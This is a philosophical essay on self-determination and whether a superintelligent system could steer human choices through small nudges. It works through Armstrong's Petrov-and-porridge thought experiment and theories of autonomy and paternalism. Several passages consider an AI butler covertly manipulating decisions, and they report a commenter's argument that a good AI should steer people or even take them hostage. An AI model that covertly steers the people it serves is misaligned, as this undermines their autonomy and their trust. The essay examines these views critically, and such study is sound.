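# The value of self-determination, and whether a superintelligent system could steer human choices through small nudges

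## The question and the terms it needs

Self-determination, which philosophers also call personal autonomy, means running one's life by one's own choices and for one's own reasons. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it is worth and what takes it away. Force and threats can undermine it, and so can knowledge of how a person will decide, though that danger is less familiar. Someone who could foresee how a different greeting or breakfast would change a woman's decision could choose whichever led to the decision he wanted, without threatening or lying to her. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested in this danger because a machine might one day predict people's decisions that well.

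The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong built a thought experiment around this question in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a short essay on an idea he developed with Rebecca Gorman. It features a real person, Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported five incoming American missiles. His orders were to report any launch to the leadership. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that he froze briefly, then rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He put the odds that he was right at 50-50, and he knew he was right only when twenty-three minutes had passed without an explosion. Armstrong assumes that Soviet forces were ready to launch on a warning alone. This is historically doubtful, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

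### Six versions of one night

Armstrong asks whether Petrov had free will when he made his decision, starting with the incident as it happened and then changing the story a little at a time.

In the plain case, Petrov has already made his decision and everybody knows what it was. The next version changes only the time, so the alarm is still sounding and Petrov has not yet decided. Anyone who grants that the undecided Petrov has free will must also grant that the Petrov of the history books had it, since the passing of time does not retroactively remove it. In another version, the night is over but nobody else has learned what he decided. This differs from the plain case only in what other people know, and it would be odd if Petrov's free will depended on that.

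The fourth version adds the knowledge that Petrov had porridge that morning and would have decided the other way if he had eaten eggs. (Armstrong invented the breakfast.) Nobody chose the porridge to influence his decision. But the decision depended on something unrelated to missiles, and knowing this is more troubling than merely knowing what he decided.

The reason is less obvious. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argues that people picture the will as a source of action with no causes behind it, so every cause they discover feels like a loss of will. He can see himself as somewhat "puppeteered" by the hormone that an empty stomach releases. If he is right about where the feeling comes from, unease over the eggs is poor evidence that Petrov lost anything, because breakfast was among the causes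 of his decision before anyone found out. But there may be a second source of unease that Byrnes's explanation doesn't address, which is that what Petrov ate for breakfast has no bearing on whether the satellite was right.

In the fifth version, somebody gave Petrov the porridge in order to settle what he would decide. The porridge now has a purpose, but Petrov experiences the same morning, with the same bowl, alarm and doubts. Armstrong remarks that the story has again merely added knowledge, since someone had to decide what Petrov ate, and he asks why the purpose should matter. This understates the change, because the story now includes a person with an aim and the means to achieve it. If eggs would have kept Petrov quiet and porridge would not, that person would have given him eggs. One reader of the essay commented that the cook seems to replace Petrov as the protagonist. Philosophers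 disagree about whether this makes the decision any less Petrov's.

In the last version, a gunman holds Petrov hostage and forces him to keep the report to himself. This is plainly wrong, yet Armstrong thinks Petrov has as much free will, in the philosophical sense, as before. He could previously report or keep quiet, and now he can keep quiet or die. Armstrong concludes that free will depends on outside features as well as inner ones, which fits poorly with his claim that Petrov's free will is undiminished. It would be clearer to say that "free will" is being used in two senses. Petrov can still choose, but the gunman has taken away one of his options. Armstrong in effect accepts this, because he stops asking whether an AI could guarantee people free will and asks instead that it avoid what he calls manipulation, as practiced by the cook, and coercion, as practiced by the gunman.

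### The breakfast that someone must serve

A rule against meddling in people's decisions is hard to follow when every option affects them. Armstrong imagines an AI butler that has to bring Petrov his breakfast and knows that eggs lead to one decision and porridge to the other. If it brings nothing, Petrov goes hungry, which has consequences too. Letting Petrov order for himself only partly helps, because his choices are limited to what someone has bought for the kitchen. Keeping the butler ignorant would help, but Armstrong thinks it foolish to try to constrain an AI by restricting what it knows.

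In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a human in a position like the butler's, the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes influences what people take. She could arrange the food to make her customers best off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as fat as possible, and Thaler and Sunstein asked whether anyone would recommend the last two. The random policy looks even worse for the butler, since it would leave a nuclear war to chance. The butler also knows what this one man will do after each bowl, whereas the director knows only a tendency that holds across a crowd of customers.

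Thaler and Sunstein conclude that since some influence is unavoidable, planners may as well use it for people's good. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable is not enough to make this use of it permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a case that shows why. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Although some bumping was inevitable, Jones did not have to push his rival out. Similarly, the butler cannot avoid influencing Petrov, but it does not follow that this influence must decide the menu. Armstrong proposes a form of indifference, in which the system knows the effect and gives it no weight.

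One of his readers objected to the premise that knowledge by itself makes no difference. Suppose an adult gives a child what looks like a water pistol but fires a deadly chemical. The child chooses to pull the trigger, but the adult is still responsible for the deaths, and more responsible the better he could foresee them. This seems right about blame, but it does not show that foresight is manipulation. An AI butler that knows serving eggs will lead to war, and serves them only because eggs are scheduled for that day, has not manipulated anyone, though its makers would bear serious blame.

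### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. According to the encyclopedia's discussion of terminology, philosophers have no single concept of free will, but they have mostly been interested in the control a person needs in order to be morally responsible. A driver who jumps a red light because he is late has that control, but one whose first epileptic seizure carries him through the light does not. Acting freely also requires more than an absence of obstacles. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone brainwashes Allison during her nap so that she wants to walk her dog. Nothing prevents her from going out, but she does not go freely.

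Self-determination is different from free will. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe it as self-rule, which includes working out one's own sense of what matters and making the important decisions of one's life by it. They distinguish it from the "functional autonomy" of a robot vacuum cleaner, which runs without an operator but has no view about what is worth doing. A grown man who takes up the trade his father picked and votes as his father votes, without ever asking whether he agrees, may be fully responsible for everything he does. He has free will in the sense just given, but he is hardly running his own life. Laitinen and Sahlgren, following Kant, count such blind obedience as being ruled by something other than oneself. Early modern philosophers commonly used "self-determination" for one of the two aspects of free will, so the term may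 have that meaning in older texts.

Steering means choosing one's words or actions for their effect on another person's decision. A daughter who waits until her father has eaten before she asks for the car is steering him. A friend who uses honest arguments to change someone's mind is also steering, so the word does not imply blame. Rain influences whether people go for a walk, but that is not steering, because nobody chose the rain for its effect.

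A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts what people choose without removing an option or much changing its cost. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. Banning crisps is not, because it removes an option. Defaults are also nudges. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which initial enrolment in a retirement savings plan rose from 49 percent to 86 percent when employees were enrolled unless they opted out. Some definitions require a nudge to aim at better choices, but sweets beside a supermarket till work the same way, so it seems best to leave the aim out of the definition. The porridge is not strictly a nudge, since it acts on Petrov himself and doesn't change how his options are presented. It is steering by small means, of which nudges are one familiar kind.

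Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening them or removing their options, as when a landlord tells a tenant to drop her complaint or lose the flat. Armstrong thinks coercion is the easiest of these wrongs to define, because people feel it when their options narrow. If they don't notice the narrowing, he calls it manipulation.

Manipulation is influence that is wrongful or suspect but uses neither force nor honest persuasion. An everyday example is the guilt trip. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons, can also nag her or make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. There is no agreement on what these tactics have in common. If manipulation is always wrong, it can't include every influence between coercion and argument, because then a warm welcome or a good breakfast would be wrong too. Byrnes suspects that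 no definition will work, and that the concept becomes harder to apply the better one can model a person. Writers on free will also use the word for something far more drastic, the reprogramming of most or all of a mind.

Paternalism is interfering with or influencing a person's choice for her own good without her agreement. Standard examples are seat belt laws and doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient. Some definitions are broader than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) requires the interference to be against the person's will, which would exclude the cafeteria director. Thaler and Sunstein's definition includes her, because they call a policy paternalistic if its makers chose it in order to influence people's choices for their benefit. *Internal and External Paternalism* takes a middle course. It counts interference with someone's decision-making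 as well as with her liberty, but only if the interference goes against her will or values or happens without her consent. On any of these definitions, the cook who gives Petrov porridge to prevent a war is not a paternalist, because he does it for everyone else's sake.

### Three questions

Arguments about the butler tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether choosing for oneself is valuable and, if so, whether for its own sake or for its consequences. The second is whether a system could steer people's choices through something as small as a breakfast. The third is whether doing so would be wrong.

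Even if choosing for oneself has value, overriding someone's choice is not always wrong. A reader told Armstrong that an AI ought to serve Petrov the porridge, and that even taking him hostage would be right if there were no better way to save the lives at stake. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was a clearly positive case, but he still valued "a certain level of non-manipulation". These views are consistent, because something valuable can be outweighed. But the Petrov case is a poor guide to ordinary life, since almost anything looks permissible if it prevents a nuclear war. Far less is at stake when a system picks its greeting so that a woman will take one job over another.

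An attempt to control someone's decision can also be wrong even if it could not have worked. The reader with the water pistol pointed out that a man who pulls the trigger of a gun can be guilty of attempted murder even if the gun, unknown to him, was empty. By the same reasoning, a cook who serves porridge believing it will determine someone's decision has tried to take over that decision, even if breakfast has no effect on it.

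Whether breakfast actually makes a difference is a question of fact that the thought experiment cannot settle, because Armstrong stipulates the answer. He supposes that eggs would have changed the decision and that somebody knows it. The second supposition is much more demanding than the first. Nobody can run the same morning twice, so experiments can only measure differences between groups. In the savings plan, on the simplest reading, 49 of every hundred employees would have joined at once under either rule and 14 would have stayed out under either, which leaves 37 whose decision depended on the default. The percentages do not identify those 37 people, but someone with the kind of knowledge the cook has in the story could.

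A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting what particular people will do. A husband who knows which evening to bring up a move abroad has a little of this skill. No superintelligent system exists, so nobody has measured how much better one would be at it. Researchers can measure how existing AI systems and ordinary changes in surroundings affect people's choices, and then extrapolate. They could underestimate a more capable system, which might find influences that no experimenter has thought to try. They could also overestimate it, because a single decision might depend on too many small things for even a very capable system to predict.

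## The view that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself

Hardly anyone disputes that choosing for oneself usually helps people get what they want. The stronger claim is that choosing has value even when it does not help. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen about two starving people. One has no food, while the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat if she wanted to. Sen thinks the second is better off overall. He notes that one could say they end up with different things, since fasting is not the same as merely starving. But the outcomes differ because only one of the two could have eaten.

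*Autonomy and Options*, by Wall, treats self-determination as part of well-being. On this view, a person who runs her own life is better off in that respect, whether or not she cares about it. Others think her self-determination should be respected even when it does her no good, which is why a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept both ideas and add that self-determination is part of human dignity. If an AI butler picks its greeting so that a woman will take one job over another, the idea about well-being bears on whether her life has become worse, and the idea about respect bears on whether the butler has treated her badly.

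Many writers assume without argument that self-determination makes a life better. Wall lists this among his assumptions, and the philosopher David Enoch does much the same in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), where he writes that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, a better one, "or so I here assume". John Stuart Mill is a better source for an argument.

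### Mill's guided man

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gave several reasons for not simply following custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they have interpreted it correctly, their way of living may not suit a particular person. And even if a custom is good and suits him, following it only because it is the custom develops none of his distinctively human abilities. A guide who knew everything about a person would remove all of these objections except the last, so Mill's case against such a guide has to rest on that one.

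Mill says that a man who plans his own life has to observe, foresee, gather what he needs for a decision, tell one thing from another, decide, and then stick to his decision. He admits that a man could be "guided in some good path" without doing any of this, but asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for them, although he considers those people starved specimens of what human nature could produce.

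The automatons are weaker evidence than the guided man that choosing is valuable in itself. Replacing people with machines would also remove their friendships and pleasures, so our reluctance to do it may have little to do with choosing. The guided man keeps all of that and lacks only the use of his own judgment. But part of what Mill says about him concerns the results of choosing. Mill says the mind, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, which is a reason to choose only if a stronger mind is worth having. Elsewhere in the book, in a line that Wall quotes, Mill goes further and says that a person's own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own, not because the plan itself is better than any other.

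Mill was thinking of people who had stopped using their judgment, but the woman with the butler still uses hers. She compares the salaries, imagines the commute and makes up her mind. The greeting changes the outcome without replacing any of this work. Mill also requires that a person's desires be his own, because otherwise he has no more character than a steam engine. One greeting would hardly change what she wants, but years of them might. Mill describes people who have followed custom for so long that they no longer have a nature of their own to follow, and a butler that influenced every decision could perhaps have a similar effect on someone who thought hard about each one.

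### Raz's conditions

Joseph Raz says more than Mill about the circumstances a person needs to be autonomous. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes the autonomous person as part author of her own life. He says this requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz uses two examples to explain why autonomy requires adequate options. A man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough food to survive but only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She can think only about escape, so all her choices, though momentous, are about staying alive. Neither has much control over the course of their life, even if nobody put them in that situation.

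Raz also thinks autonomy has value only when a person uses it in pursuit of something good. A man who freely chooses to be cruel is no better for having chosen it, and may well be worse. This doesn't imply that only results matter, because a worthwhile aim may be needed for choosing to have value without being the source of that value. Similarly, a joke is funny only to people who understand the language, but it doesn't follow that the language makes it funny. Wall is more permissive, and thinks a person can live autonomously while pursuing something worthless, provided she thinks it worth pursuing and her will is her own. He also thinks some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of options.

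The independence requirement matters most for the butler. Wall argues for a similar requirement by describing a person with exemplary powers of reflection and self-control, whom someone else steers by shaping how he uses them. Intuitively, this person isn't living on his own terms, so doing that must take more than good mental abilities. That seems right about this extreme case. It is harder to be sure about a single warm greeting, and if the greeting isn't manipulation, Raz's condition doesn't obviously rule it out.

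### Hurka's ten options

Thomas Hurka's paper "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) tries to explain why having options is good in itself. According to Gustafsson, Hurka treats agency as an ideal that consists in having a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. Suppose Ann takes the only option she has, and Beth takes the same option from among ten. Both bring that option about, but Beth also determines that the other nine do not come about, whereas circumstances had already ruled them out for Ann. Hurka writes that to have ten options is "to be able to say no nine times". Beth has therefore determined ten facts, while Ann has determined one.

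Counting refusals makes long menus look very good. A shopper facing a hundred jams would settle ten times as many facts as Beth, and it is hard to believe that her life is better for it. Hurka's answer is that trivial options add little, because the agency worth having concerns goals that structure days or years of a life. This deals with the jam. (Laitinen and Sahlgren make a similar point with an example from Charles Taylor, who contrasts restrictions on religion with having to stop at a red light.)

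It does not deal with a case that Gustafsson describes. An employer tells a worker that she may keep her salary or accept any of many lower ones, and does not pressure her to take a cut. A large pay cut would affect her for years, so these options are not trivial in Hurka's sense. By turning them all down she settles many more facts than before, yet it is implausible that the employer has given her anything of value. Refusing an option seems to matter only if there was some reason to take it.

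Gustafsson also has a more general argument, which is meant to show that freedom of choice has no value in itself at all. It uses three options. A person can buy insurance, skip it, or get it free. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy or skip, but no reasonable person would prefer either to getting it free. The argument compares menus only by how valuable the freedom of choice in them is:

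- A menu of all three options is no better than a menu of free insurance alone, because the extra options are ones that nobody has reason to take. It is no worse either, since adding options takes nothing away. So the two menus are equally good.
- For the same reason, the menu of all three is at least as good as a menu of buying and skipping.
- A menu of buying and skipping is better than a menu of buying alone, since reasonable people could go either way.
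- It follows that free insurance alone is a better menu than buying alone. But each of these menus has one item and so offers no choice, which means that neither can offer better freedom of choice than the other.

At least one of the assumptions must be rejected, and Gustafsson rejects the one that says having a choice between buying and skipping is better than having buying as the only option. This means rejecting the intrinsic value of freedom of choice.

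Hurka would reject the first step, because he thinks that even clearly worse options add something, but the salary case makes that hard to accept. It seems more promising to say that adding an option can sometimes take something away. Once free insurance is available, there is nothing left to weigh. The economist Robert Sugden made this point about a choice between two dental operations, one painful and one with side effects, when a third has neither drawback. The larger menu is easier to choose from because it no longer calls for a significant decision. Gustafsson replies that, on this view, gaining an option only very slightly better than the others would make the person worse off overall, which he thinks a liberal can't accept. The reply has some force, but it depends on the value belonging to the menu. For Wall, autonomy is a pattern that runs through a life, and options are conditions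 for it. Someone who agrees with him can say that a life of weighing serious alternatives is good without saying that every occasion for weighing them is better than a slightly better outcome that takes no thought.

Gerald Dworkin, in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), argues that having more options is not always better. Choosing takes time and information. Once an option exists, people can be blamed for not taking it, as parents can be for not having a prenatal test. New options can also expose people to pressure from others. Dworkin thinks choice has value, but he denies that having more of it is good in itself. He finds intrinsic value in being recognized as someone capable of choosing.

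Much of Dworkin's argument is compatible with Mill and Raz, because the drawbacks he describes count against endless choice. Raz asks for an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one, and Wall explicitly rejects the maxim that more is better. People live on their own terms partly by making commitments such as marriage, which close off options. Some options also tempt people away from plans they care about, as the sirens' song would have tempted Ulysses.

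His claim about recognition is a deeper challenge, because it places the value in recognition rather than in choosing. But a woman's family might sincerely regard her as a capable adult, say so often, and still arrange her work, her home and her marriage before she can choose any of them. She has the recognition, at least in words. Someone could reply that real recognition would mean letting her decide, but then her deciding matters after all.

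### When a steerer has settled the answer

Hurka's count works less well for steering than for long menus. Suppose Beth still has all ten options, but someone has worked out that a warm greeting will lead her to the third and a curt one to the seventh. He greets her warmly. Beth takes the third option and rejects the other nine, just as she would have if nobody had planned anything, so on a simple count she has lost nothing. But the steerer has also determined all ten of these outcomes. If two people can each fully determine an outcome, Beth loses nothing on Hurka's argument. If they have to share the credit, her share shrinks as the steerer's predictions improve, but the argument then needs a rule for dividing credit, which counting options does not provide.

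The case changes if the steerer had other greetings in reserve and would have kept trying until Beth took the third option. Wall describes someone who deliberates over several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one she really had. She would have made the same decision anyway, yet she judges that her choice lacked something. Beth could reasonably feel the same, since whatever she had leaned towards, she would have ended up with the third. (Whether a person in that position can still have free will is a separate dispute.)

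In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines three machines, each meant to supply something the previous one lacked. The experience machine stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects people to refuse a lifetime in it, partly because they want to do these things, not just experience doing them. He also thinks a user would have no definite character, so he adds a transformation machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be. He then adds a result machine, which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. He expects people to be uneasy even then, and he thinks the most disturbing thing about the machines is their "living of our lives for us".

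The result machine matters most here because its user gets real results instead of an illusion. If something is still missing, it is her own part in bringing them about. People's reluctance to use the machines doesn't prove that something is missing, since they may distrust the engineers or prefer the life they know. But even if Nozick is right, a woman whom the butler steers is in a better position than any user of Nozick's machines, because she really takes the job, with her own character, in the real world. Nozick's argument shows at most that she would lose something if the butler took the job for her. If she also loses something when the butler only makes sure that she will take it, another argument is needed to explain why.

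### Enoch on having the say

Enoch's later paper *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023) offers an explanation. It separates two values that usually go together, sovereignty, which means having the final say, and non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments. Enoch imagines that he is firmly committed to a diet but weak in the presence of dessert. If he eats it, he has the final say but betrays his commitments. If his son takes the plate away over his protests, he keeps to the diet but loses the final say.

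A small nudge need not take away a person's say or lead him to act against his commitments. In another of Enoch's cases, a man who cares about keeping kosher is sometimes tempted by bacon, so the owner of the cafeteria helps him by putting it away from eye level, and he walks past it. He had the say, because he could have taken the bacon just as easily, and he did what his commitments require. Enoch still thinks the man's choice falls short of the full ideal.

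He explains why by comparing the man to an archer. If an archer shoots skilfully but a lucky gust carries her arrow to the bullseye, the hit is not due to her skill and is less of an achievement. Full autonomy similarly requires that the man live by his commitments because he had the say. However, a good explanation of why he did not take the bacon has to mention where the owner put it. The man had the say and lived by his commitments, but the owner broke the connection between the two.

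This describes the contented woman better than the earlier arguments do. If the job suits her, she is glad she took it, and she could have declined it, then she has both sovereignty and non-alienation, and Enoch can still say what is missing. She differs from a person Wall describes, who lacks sovereignty altogether because she never had any control over her life, even though it happens to be the one she would have chosen.

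Enoch thinks the loss is a matter of degree. The stronger a nudge's effect, the less the outcome is due to the person having had the say, so a steerer who could predict her decisions almost perfectly would leave very little of the outcome to her. He accepts that an attractive presentation or a lecturer's jokes also take away a little autonomy, and concludes that people are seldom fully autonomous. In one of his examples, which is close to the butler's greeting, someone waits until after a good dinner to bring up the holiday he wants, because he knows his partner is more agreeable then. Doing this once may seem harmless, and Enoch leaves open whether it is wrong, but he asks doubtful readers to imagine a relationship in which nearly every exchange is like this.

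The weak point in Enoch's account is the word "because". Every decision has countless causes, including a colleague's friendly greeting that morning and the temperature of the room. Enoch does not want all of these to count against autonomy, so he considers only the causes that belong in a good explanation of the decision, and he accepts that which ones belong depends on the context in which someone asks for it. This is awkward if autonomy is part of what makes a life go well, since the woman's life should not get worse because the person asking about her decision is a psychologist interested in the greeting rather than her mother, who isn't. Enoch suggests that only contexts relevant to the person herself might count, but admits he is not sure how to draw the line. Until someone does, his account convincingly describes what seems wrong with steering but is less secure as proof that the contented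 woman has lost something.

### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have tested whether people want to decide for themselves even when it costs them money. In "The Control Premium" (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers separately asked participants how likely they thought each person was to be right. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the decisions if they cared only about expected earnings, but they did so in 64.9 percent. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

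This could be pride, or participants may have been more confident in themselves than they reported. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz used a design that avoids this problem in "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014). One participant could choose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, or could hand both decisions to another participant. More effort made success more likely. Before learning what the other person would do, the first participant stated the least effort from that person that would make handing over acceptable. At that level of effort, keeping the decisions and handing them over should have been equally attractive to the first participant.

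Keeping the decision and handing it over each amounted to a lottery, with known chances of particular payments to both people. The experimenters later offered the same participants these lotteries as plain gambles, with no decision attached, and measured how much certain money each was worth to them. If participants had cared only about the payments, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery from handing over about 17 percent more, which means they had been demanding better odds before they would let someone else decide. Their attitudes to risk or to the other person's earnings can't easily explain this, because those attitudes apply equally to the plain gambles.

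Many people do seem to want control for its own sake. That is some evidence against the idea that philosophers invented this value, and it would have surprised Mill, who complained that most people were indifferent to it. But wanting control does not show that it is worth having. A gambler may pay to throw the dice himself, but that gives nobody else a reason to think it matters who throws them. Conversely, on Wall's view, self-determination would be good even for people who had no wish for it.

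The participants in both experiments also knew who would be deciding, so they could see that they were about to give up the decision, and they put a price on it. Someone whose butler has steered her by picking the right greeting believes that she has kept the decision, so she has no reason to pay for it. Neither experiment measured what she would pay to avoid being steered if she knew about it.

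## The view that choice is valuable for its results, and the case for being guided

People may want to make their own decisions simply because they expect to decide better than anyone else would for them. Someone in a restaurant usually orders her own meal because she knows what she likes. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that this reason for choosing depends on the circumstances. It weakens if he is drunk or eager to impress his companions with his French. It also depends on who else could order. In an exotic restaurant, he may be more likely to enjoy his meal if a more sophisticated friend picks it.

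If choosing were valuable only for its results, it would become less valuable whenever a better judge was available. If someone else could foresee exactly how much a diner would enjoy each dish, the diner's choosing for himself would have no value. Mill defended liberty partly by claiming that no such judge exists. He thought the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. His claim was about the judges available in 1859, and it could stop being true.

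### From defaults to bans

Behavioural economists have since collected many cases in which people choose badly by their own standards. Thaler and Sunstein drew a mild conclusion from them, that a planner should arrange options so that people end up better off but leave them free to choose otherwise. They call this libertarian paternalism. Since the planner often can't tell what would make people better off, they suggest that she could pick the option most people would take if they had to choose explicitly, make everyone choose, or set whichever default the fewest people opt out of. Each of these methods still uses people's choices as the best available evidence of what is good for them.

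In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly (2013) thinks this does not go far enough. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory saving and limit how much people can borrow. She gives the example of a man about to drink antifreeze that he takes for a sports drink. Anyone would grab his arm, even if he had heard the warning and refused to believe it. Conly thinks smokers are in essentially the same position, because they are gravely mistaken about how to get what they themselves want, and telling them so does not work. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults smoked in spite of the warnings and the price.

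But the man with the antifreeze would put it down once he believed the warning, whereas many smokers believe the warnings and smoke anyway. Conly replies that there is no clear line between lacking a fact and failing to appreciate it, just as there is none between making cigarettes unaffordable and making them illegal. Even if she is right, the clearest cases on each side still differ. Her positive proposal is easier to defend. She would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each interference, measuring the benefits by people's own goals and counting their resentment as a drawback. A law that drove people crazy would not be worth having. She also thinks it is better to stop companies from making cigarettes than to punish the people who smoke them.

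Conly calls libertarian paternalism "the worst of both worlds" because it disrespects people's judgment by exploiting their biases, yet leaves the bad options open, so many people still take them. The second objection would not apply if nudges worked well enough. A butler that knew which greeting would stop each smoker from lighting up could achieve what a ban achieves while shops still sold cigarettes. That would leave only the objection about respect, which does not concern results.

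Better prediction also weakens the case for Conly's limits on interference. She would not have the government arrange marriages or keep people out of careers, largely because nobody knows enough to do it well. A film studio once reported that Fred Astaire couldn't sing or act, and J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips. Conly adds that people may be happy in work they are not especially good at, and that stopping someone from marrying the person she wants would harm her greatly. But a perfect predictor would know who would be happy. A woman whom a butler steers with a greeting doesn't notice that anything has stopped her, so she has nothing to resent. If choice matters only for its results, and interference harms people only in ways they feel, then steering is easiest to justify when it is secret, even in love and work.

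### Hiring a better judge

Conly has governments in mind, but a person could also choose to hand over her decisions. The philosopher Mikhail Valdman defends this idea in "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010) and denies that managing one's own life is valuable in itself. People already hire accountants to handle their taxes, and nobody thinks this makes their lives worse. On Valdman's view, if a firm could run the rest of a woman's affairs better than she could, judged by her own values, she would lose nothing of intrinsic value by hiring it.

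AI could make such a service cheap. Sunstein's "Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI" (2024) proposes tools that would help consumers who lack information or neglect their own future interests, for example by finding the car that will cost them least over its lifetime. The tools are meant to improve on ordinary nudges, which treat everyone alike, by personalizing their help. Philipp Koralus's *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), which criticizes this line of thought, cites research finding that warning labels for sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control, who need them most, and more effect on people who don't need them and dislike them. Sunstein would still leave consumers a good deal of freedom because they want different things. He also warns that sellers might take over the tools, and that AI has biases of its own.

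A more general argument for deferring to AI is based on what forecasters call the outside view. As the Cosmos Institute explains in *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, on this view people are fallible and biased, so they do better to rely on broad patterns and base rates than on their own impressions. This supports consulting a machine, but it does not obviously support letting the machine choose a person's breakfast in order to bring about a particular decision.

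In a comment on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, the reader who told Armstrong that a good AI should steer Petrov argued that manipulation is bad when it harms people and good when it helps them make better decisions. The reader said that people hire psychotherapists, fitness instructors and teachers to manipulate them into becoming better, and asked why an AI shouldn't do the same. The reader also mentioned the ban on lead, crediting it with halving crime.

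But "helping people make better decisions" can mean improving their judgment or only getting them to decide correctly in a particular case. A teacher, or a ban on a poison that damages the brain, improves people's judgment. The porridge only makes Petrov decide correctly on one night, and he would be no better at judging the next alarm. Someone who cares only about results can reply that this doesn't matter if the butler will be there next time too. The reply is consistent, but it assumes the butler will always be there and always be right, which nobody can assume about a teacher or a therapist.

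### A present from a perfect predictor

Scanlon thinks choosing has more than one kind of value. The diner's choice in the restaurant has what Scanlon calls predictive value, because it is a good guide to what the diner will enjoy. A choice has demonstrative value when it expresses something about the person who makes it. It has symbolic value when losing it would imply that the person is less competent than others. For example, Scanlon might order for himself to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food.

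His example of demonstrative value is an anniversary present for his wife. She would be more likely to get something she wanted if she chose it herself, but he wants to choose it so that it reflects his feelings about her. Suppose a perfect predictor offers to help him. It could do this in several ways.

It could tell him that she would enjoy a certain green scarf more than anything else he could afford. His own choice would then have no predictive value, since he could at best pick the same scarf. But if he buys it on that advice, the gift doesn't show how well he remembers what she likes.

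Alternatively, the predictor could work out what the husband would have bought after an afternoon in the shops and have it delivered before he leaves the house. This present matches his taste exactly, so it has some demonstrative value. But Scanlon says that a present also shows a willingness to spend time on it, and the husband has spent none. Perhaps he would have spent the afternoon looking, but his wife could reasonably prefer that he had actually done it.

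Or the predictor could steer the husband by suggesting another way home, knowing that he will pass a shop window, see the scarf and remember that his wife once admired one like it. He goes in, compares the colours and buys it. This present shows nearly everything that Scanlon wanted it to, because the husband's memory and affection led him to buy it. It would show much less if the predictor had made him so hungry and hurried that he bought the first thing he saw. So a steered choice can keep most of its demonstrative value if the steerer relies on the qualities that the choice is meant to express, rather than bypassing them. The porridge bypasses them, since Petrov's silence is little evidence of his judgment if his breakfast accounts for it.

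Choice can also keep its symbolic value when prediction is perfect, but that value depends on what other people do. If the man's family makes him use a predictor because he is very bad at choosing presents, they slight him. The slight would disappear if every husband used one, because nobody would then expect him to choose without it.

Someone who cares only about results could accept most of this. If the husband wants to choose the present himself, having chosen it is one of the results he wants, and a good guide would leave him to it. This makes the position more plausible, but the guide now has to know how much each choice means to each person, which Scanlon calls the "fully individualized value" of a choice. A perfect predictor would know this value, but Scanlon says moral arguments usually have to rely on rough assumptions instead, such as that people care a great deal about whom they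 live with.

Scanlon also wants to pick his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better, and he feels this more strongly about his career and how he lives. Unlike Conly's main reason for leaving careers and marriages alone, this one would hold even if people could predict perfectly how they would turn out. Few people express themselves through their choice of pension fund, so the case for a good guide is much stronger there. Scanlon thinks paternalistic laws are likely to seem justified when people risk a very serious loss, choose under conditions that make them poor judges of it, express little of themselves by choosing, and make the mistake so commonly that the law does not single out any group as inferior. He thinks he loses almost nothing by having to wear a seat belt, though he grants that others disagree. A woman's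 choice of job, by contrast, expresses a good deal about her, however well the butler can predict how it will turn out.

### What the guide knows and wants

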